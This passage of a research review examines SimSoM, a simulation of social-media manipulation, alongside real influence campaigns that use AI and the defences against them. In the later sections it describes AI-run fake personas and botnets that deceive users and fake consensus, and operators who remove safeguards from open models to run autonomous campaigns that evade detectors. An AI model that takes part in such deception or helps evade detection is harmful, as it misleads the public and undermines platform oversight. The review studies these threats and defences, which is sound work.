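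Their work supports SimSoM's general design more than its figures for manipulation. Their agents follow an average of three accounts, compared with about 180 in the 2024 network, and they did not test infiltration, flooding or deception. They also caution that their effect sizes may not apply to other platforms, languages or topics.

### Exposure and belief

SimSoM models people's feeds but not their opinions, so even if it modeled feeds perfectly, it would not show how bad actors change what people think. Truong and colleagues note that in models of opinion, a small committed minority can pull a whole population to its view once the minority passes a critical size.

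The best-known evidence on real exposure concerns the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts around the 2016 US election. For a 2023 study in Nature Communications, Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed American Twitter users, collected posts from the accounts these users followed, and matched them against Twitter's list of posts from the Russian campaign. Most exposure was indirect, such as when someone a user followed retweeted a Russian account. This fits SimSoM's picture of well-meaning users who spread bad actors' messages further.

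Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Like SimSoM, the study inferred exposure from who follows whom, so it could miss posts that an algorithm recommended. It covered only one campaign on one platform, so it does not rule out effects elsewhere.

In a 2024 review of research on online misinformation, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues also found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to seek it out. In SimSoM's worst cases, by contrast, practically every agent follows dozens of bad actors. These cases might apply to a susceptible community like the one SimSoM's researchers sampled, but they are a poor guide to what the average person sees.

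However, an operation may not need to change beliefs. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University about their study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Linvill and Warren examined Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories and uses social media influencers to introduce them to communities likely to believe them. They followed 11 stories about supposed extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife, including a villa in Egypt and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery.

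The stories contained words that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelenskyy, so the researchers could measure what share of the X posts mentioning him also contained a word such as "Cartier" before and after each story appeared. That share started near zero and averaged about 8% in the week after a story's release.

The 8% figure is closer to what SimSoM measures than a survey of attitudes is, because it shows invented content taking up attention. It is not directly comparable with SimSoM's figure, though, since it is a share of posts on a single subject and SimSoM's is a share of everything in users' feeds. It also comes from a keyword count, which may include posts debunking the story. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. The 8% figure measures the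 change in conversation, but not whether any policymaker responded to it.

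## What the model implies for AI-run accounts and for defences

A bad actor in SimSoM follows a few simple rules and could stand for a person, a script or an AI agent, but the simulation contains no language model. The only adversarial use of generative AI that Truong and colleagues mention is producing appealing, low-quality content at scale. Applying the results more widely to AI-run accounts also requires arguing that AI would change a particular parameter on a real platform.

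### Which parameters AI could change

The remark by Truong and colleagues concerns deception, φ, which rises if AI makes more of an adversary's posts attractive. But SimSoM gives each message the same appeal to every reader, while a language model can write one version for a sports fan and another for someone who follows the news. Each version may appeal strongly to its intended reader but not to others, so people might reshare it less than SimSoM predicts for a high φ.

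The link between AI-generated text and flooding is a looser inference, because a short script can already flood a network without AI. AI does let fake accounts leave many differently worded comments that look like real interest. It also lets them post more distinct messages, but SimSoM has no parameter for that.

Menczer linked AI agents to infiltration in a February 2026 article that Stuff republished. He argues that the agents can hold believable conversations with many people at once and get them to follow the fake accounts. In SimSoM, adding bad actors does the same harm as giving each one more followers, so AI could help an adversary by doing either. At about 100 followers each, 5,000 personas would match the model's worst infiltration setting. Running them would take 500 people if each person could manage ten convincing personas by hand, or five if AI let each person manage a thousand.

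The most worrying implication is that AI personas could win followers among authentic users, because infiltration does the most harm in the model. SimSoM is also least informative about this implication, because it takes the followers as an input. Finding out whether AI personas can win them requires evidence from real campaigns.

### The fox8 botnet

Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer documented an early case in 2023. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, the Observatory on Social Media's summary of their paper, describes a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen images, replied to and retweeted one another, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. The researchers named the network fox8 after one of those sites.

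Researchers found the fox8 network because some of its accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals word for word, including the phrase "as an AI language model". More careful operators would have filtered these out, so fox8 is little evidence of how many better-run networks existed at the time.

Menczer says that the bots' conversations with each other and with real users led the platform's recommendation algorithm to show their posts more widely, and that the bots gained many followers. If so, fake engagement can itself produce infiltration, whereas in SimSoM flooding never gains a bad actor new followers.

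Software that looks for machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones, and neither could Botometer, the team's own bot detector. However, the accounts were detectable from their coordination.

### Swarms and false consensus

Menczer also co-wrote *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026). A malicious AI swarm is a coordinated group of AI-run accounts that adapt their behaviour to influence a community. In his February article, Menczer argues that a swarm that has infiltrated a community can create the illusion that most people agree with its message. People tend to believe what everyone around them seems to be saying, so many apparently independent voices could make a radical idea seem mainstream even after someone has debunked the individual claims.

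He supports this with a study he and his colleagues did "last year", in which infiltration was by far the most effective tactic. The description fits the SimSoM article of June 2024, although "last year" would mean 2025. The team's 2025 study with SimSoM was about removing illegal posts and did not compare manipulation tactics.

SimSoM supports only the first half of Menczer's argument, that infiltration can fill feeds with bad actors' messages. The model leaves out opinions, so it cannot represent agreement, real or false. Its simulated accounts also do not adapt, so they are not a swarm in Menczer's sense.

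Bad actors might need less infiltration to create a false consensus than to cause a large drop in quality. At 1% infiltration, an average agent follows about five bad actors. Five accounts would hardly matter on a topic that everyone discusses, but they could be a user's only source on a local issue that nobody else mentions. To study this, researchers would need a model that records what each message claims and how many different accounts repeat that claim to the same person.

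### What current campaigns look like

Generative AI is now standard in influence operations. In Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), every network that the company describes removing for coordinated inauthentic behaviour had used it in some form. Four of these networks show how loosely the use of AI relates to the number of followers:

| Network and audience | Instagram accounts removed | Accounts following them | Use of AI |
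|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli firm, several countries | 1,044 | about 248,000 | automated comments to boost the main accounts |
| Iran, United States | 31 | about 79,400 | some of the content |
| Iran, Azerbaijan | 96 | about 77,200 | images and videos with invented characters |
| Russia, mainly France | 8 | about 200 | complete personas with photos, videos and biographies |

The Russian network had the most elaborate personas. It invented a think tank and its analysts, and used AI to generate videos of them speaking to the camera, but it attracted almost nobody. The Iranian network aimed at Americans ran meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians to invite them to collaborate. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) presents it as an AI operation, but Meta says AI made only some of its content. These are only a few cases, but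 they suggest that a convincing persona is not enough to win followers.

Follower counts are also a poor measure of infiltration. The Record reported on another Iranian network, whose personas built relationships with people before introducing political messages. About 41,000 accounts followed the personas on Instagram, but real users barely engaged with their posts. Some of the followers may have been fake or inactive, and γ includes only real ones. Calculating γ also requires the size of the target community, because a few thousand followers are negligible among all American users but could be a large part of one activist scene.

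AI companies see operations earlier, while people are still writing the material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and used more than 250 fake accounts on X to comment on the articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. SimSoM would predict this for an adversary with plenty of content and few real followers, although Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience. Across the nine cases, the widest real reach came through state media such as radio and television, which SimSoM does not include.

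In several of Anthropic's cases, human editors ran the process and used Claude as a writer or sub-editor. Reports from September 2026 describe more automated campaigns. *Disturbing and Especially Dangerous* (Edelson, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, says The New York Times reported that Iran, China and private Israeli companies were running fully autonomous AI campaigns. In Edelson's second-hand account, the operators removed the safeguards from powerful open Chinese models and connected the models to software agents, which opened thousands of fake profiles, posted, and replied to users with almost no human involvement.

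A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of AI use:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct many fake personas, each with its own identity.
3. AI agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision.
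4. AI agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and reassign tasks among themselves.

Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as agents that keep lasting identities or roles, act on shared information and adapt to feedback while pursuing a common aim. Software can open accounts, post and reply by itself without doing all of this. The Times could therefore be right that some campaigns run almost without people, and Schroeder and colleagues could also be right that nobody has clearly shown a swarm at work. The two sources still differ in emphasis, because thousands of self-running profiles would be a larger step towards a swarm than the wording of Schroeder and colleagues' paper suggests.

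Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and AI supplying volume and translation. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no loss of credibility detected in a survey experiment. They also cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote political messages in the voice of a given persona, but note that nobody has tested such models in a coordinated real-world campaign.

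The available evidence covers only some campaigns. Anthropic can observe only people who use its models, and OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China, has the same limit. Neither company can observe an operator who runs an open model on private machines. Meta can still observe that operator's accounts on its own platforms, but it reports only on networks it has caught. DiResta (2026) points out in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that whether even the known campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question.

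### The proposed defences

Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms could detect and remove fake accounts, and make accounts that post very often prove that they are human. Platforms could also warn users about manipulation and remind them to consider accuracy before they share. The researchers varied what the bad actors did, but did not directly test any of these measures.

The model gives a rough idea of what removing accounts could achieve. If a platform removed 90% of the bad actors and the adversary did not replace them, an infiltration of 10% would do no more harm than one of 1% does now. But cheap AI personas make replacement easier, and detectors make mistakes. A detector that caught 95% of bad actors and wrongly flagged 5% of real users would remove 475 bad actors and about 500 real users from SimSoM's population.

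Truong and colleagues defend moderation against the charge that it restricts speech, as does Menczer in his article for general readers. They argue that because attention is limited, fake accounts that fill people's feeds make authentic voices less visible, so limiting those accounts protects speech. SimSoM illustrates this crowding out well, but it doesn't include authentic accounts being mistaken for fake ones, so it can't be used to compare the speech that moderation protects with the speech it removes by mistake.

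Requiring frequent posters to pass a test that they are human would work against flooding. An adversary could spread the shares over many accounts instead, but in SimSoM this would usually reduce the engagement an agent sees. Engagement there is a local count, so 64 accounts sharing once each would match one account sharing 64 times only for an agent who follows all 64. The adversary would avoid this loss on a platform that shows total engagement to everyone. In an operation that combines people and software, a person can also pass the test on behalf of the software.

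In his 2026 article, Menczer also calls for regulation that gives researchers access to platform data, limits on earning money from fake engagement, and watermarks and labels for AI-generated content. Watermarks would do little against operators who modify open models, since they could remove the watermark along with the safeguards. He puts more emphasis on detecting coordination. Even when AI accounts write differently from one another, their shared aim can leave patterns in timing, in how they move through the network and in how their stories develop. Meta's experience supports him so far. It used behaviour, technical traces and network analysis to find the inauthentic networks it identified in 2026, and judges that these methods still work against operations that use AI.

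### Friction before resharing

Accuracy reminders cannot work in the original SimSoM because its agents ignore quality when they reshare. Jahn, Rendsvig, Flammini, Menczer and colleagues changed this rule in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023). They studied friction, a small obstacle such as a prompt or quiz that appears before a user can share a post.

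The team used computer-generated networks of 1,000 agents with hubs and clusters. Feed length and the share of new posts match those in the 2024 article, but quality is much lower. They drew both quality and appeal from the probability density 2(1 − x), which has a mean of 1/3.

When an agent is about to reshare, friction stops it with probability f. An agent that has met this friction before may have learned from it, so with probability ℓ it chooses what to reshare by quality instead of appeal. The researchers ran each combination of f and ℓ 50 times.

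Friction without learning reduced the number of posts shared but did not improve their quality, because it blocked good and bad posts alike. With learning, a little friction was enough to improve it. At f = 0.1, which stops an agent in only 5% of its turns, average quality reached about 0.41 for ℓ = 0.5 and 0.47 for ℓ = 1, the latter an increase of more than a third. More friction did not raise quality further, and high levels reduced it.

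This is because one encounter with an obstacle makes an agent a potential learner for the rest of the run. At f = 0.1, the chance of avoiding every obstacle for 60 turns is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Nearly every agent therefore gets the lesson eventually, and extra friction mainly prevents agents from using it.

The gain in quality depends on the learning parameter ℓ, which Jahn and colleagues chose without measuring how much real people learn from a prompt. They proposed a field experiment to measure this, using short quizzes about a platform's rules. Even in the simulation, popularity remained only weakly related to quality, with the rank correlation between them rising from about 0 to at most 0.139.

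The study has no separate bad actors, so it does not test friction against infiltration. The rough calculation for 10% infiltration, in which bad actors' messages filled 36% of the feed, can suggest what might happen. If real users chose by quality half the time, they would pass on half as many of those messages:

x = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × 0.5 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.27. If they always chose by quality, x would fall to 0.22. Learning would stop users from spreading the bad posts further, but the posts would still arrive directly from the bad actors they follow. This calculation also assumes that users can recognise a bad post, which well-written AI text is likely to make harder. Jahn and colleagues argue that friction also raises costs for inauthentic accounts, but a language model could probably answer a multiple-choice quiz about a platform's rules.

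### How fast platforms remove illegal posts

In their audit of takedown delays, Truong and colleagues studied removal. They used a European Union database in which platforms must record their moderation decisions, and collected the 2024 decisions that five platforms had explicitly based on illegality. For each platform, they fitted a curve to the time between posting and removal:

| Platform | Decisions | Expected delay (days) |
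|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 |

Delays differ widely between types of content, which the averages don't show. On YouTube, the expected delay was 12 days for hate speech and 2,362 days for privacy violations. The curves also give little weight to the longest delays, so the researchers call these estimates optimistic. The decisions are a small and possibly unrepresentative selection, because platforms classify more than 99% of the content they moderate as breaking their own rules rather than the law.

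In the simulation, 1% of new posts are illegal. At each time step, an illegal post survives with probability e^(−1/τ), where τ is the expected delay before removal. Removed posts disappear from every feed. The researchers tried delays from two hours to 739 days and compared the results with runs that had no removal, using 70 runs for each.

Removal with an expected delay of less than nine hours cut illegal content by about 95–100%. With a delay of a day, it cut the number of people reached and views by only about 60%. Truong and colleagues write in their introduction that removal has a negligible effect once the delay exceeds a couple of weeks, but in their detailed results that point is 46 days. Judged by the 46-day threshold, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube were too slow to significantly reduce the amount of illegal content in circulation.

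Stricter deadlines might not help much. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone notices the post. Deadlines can also push platforms to remove legal posts to avoid fines. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend removing posts immediately only in obvious cases, and making doubtful posts less visible while the platform reviews them.

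The audit also does not test moderation against infiltrating AI accounts. Its illegal posts come from ordinary agents and are as appealing as any others. The platform deletes the post but leaves the account and its followers in place, so an AI persona could post again in different words. Much of what influence operations publish, such as memes and political opinions, is also legal, so the platform would have to act against the deception behind the account.

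For accounts, speed may matter even more than it does for posts, because followers accumulate. Suppose that an adversary creates c accounts a day, that each gains g real followers a day, and that the platform removes every account after T days. At any time there are cT accounts with an average age of T/2, so their total number of followers is

cT × gT/2 = cgT²/2.

Halving the time to removal would cut the total to a quarter, and the adversary would need four times as many new accounts to make up for it. AI could make those accounts cheap to create, but it could also help each one gain followers faster or stay undetected longer. Staying undetected would help the adversary most, because the total grows with the square of the time to removal.
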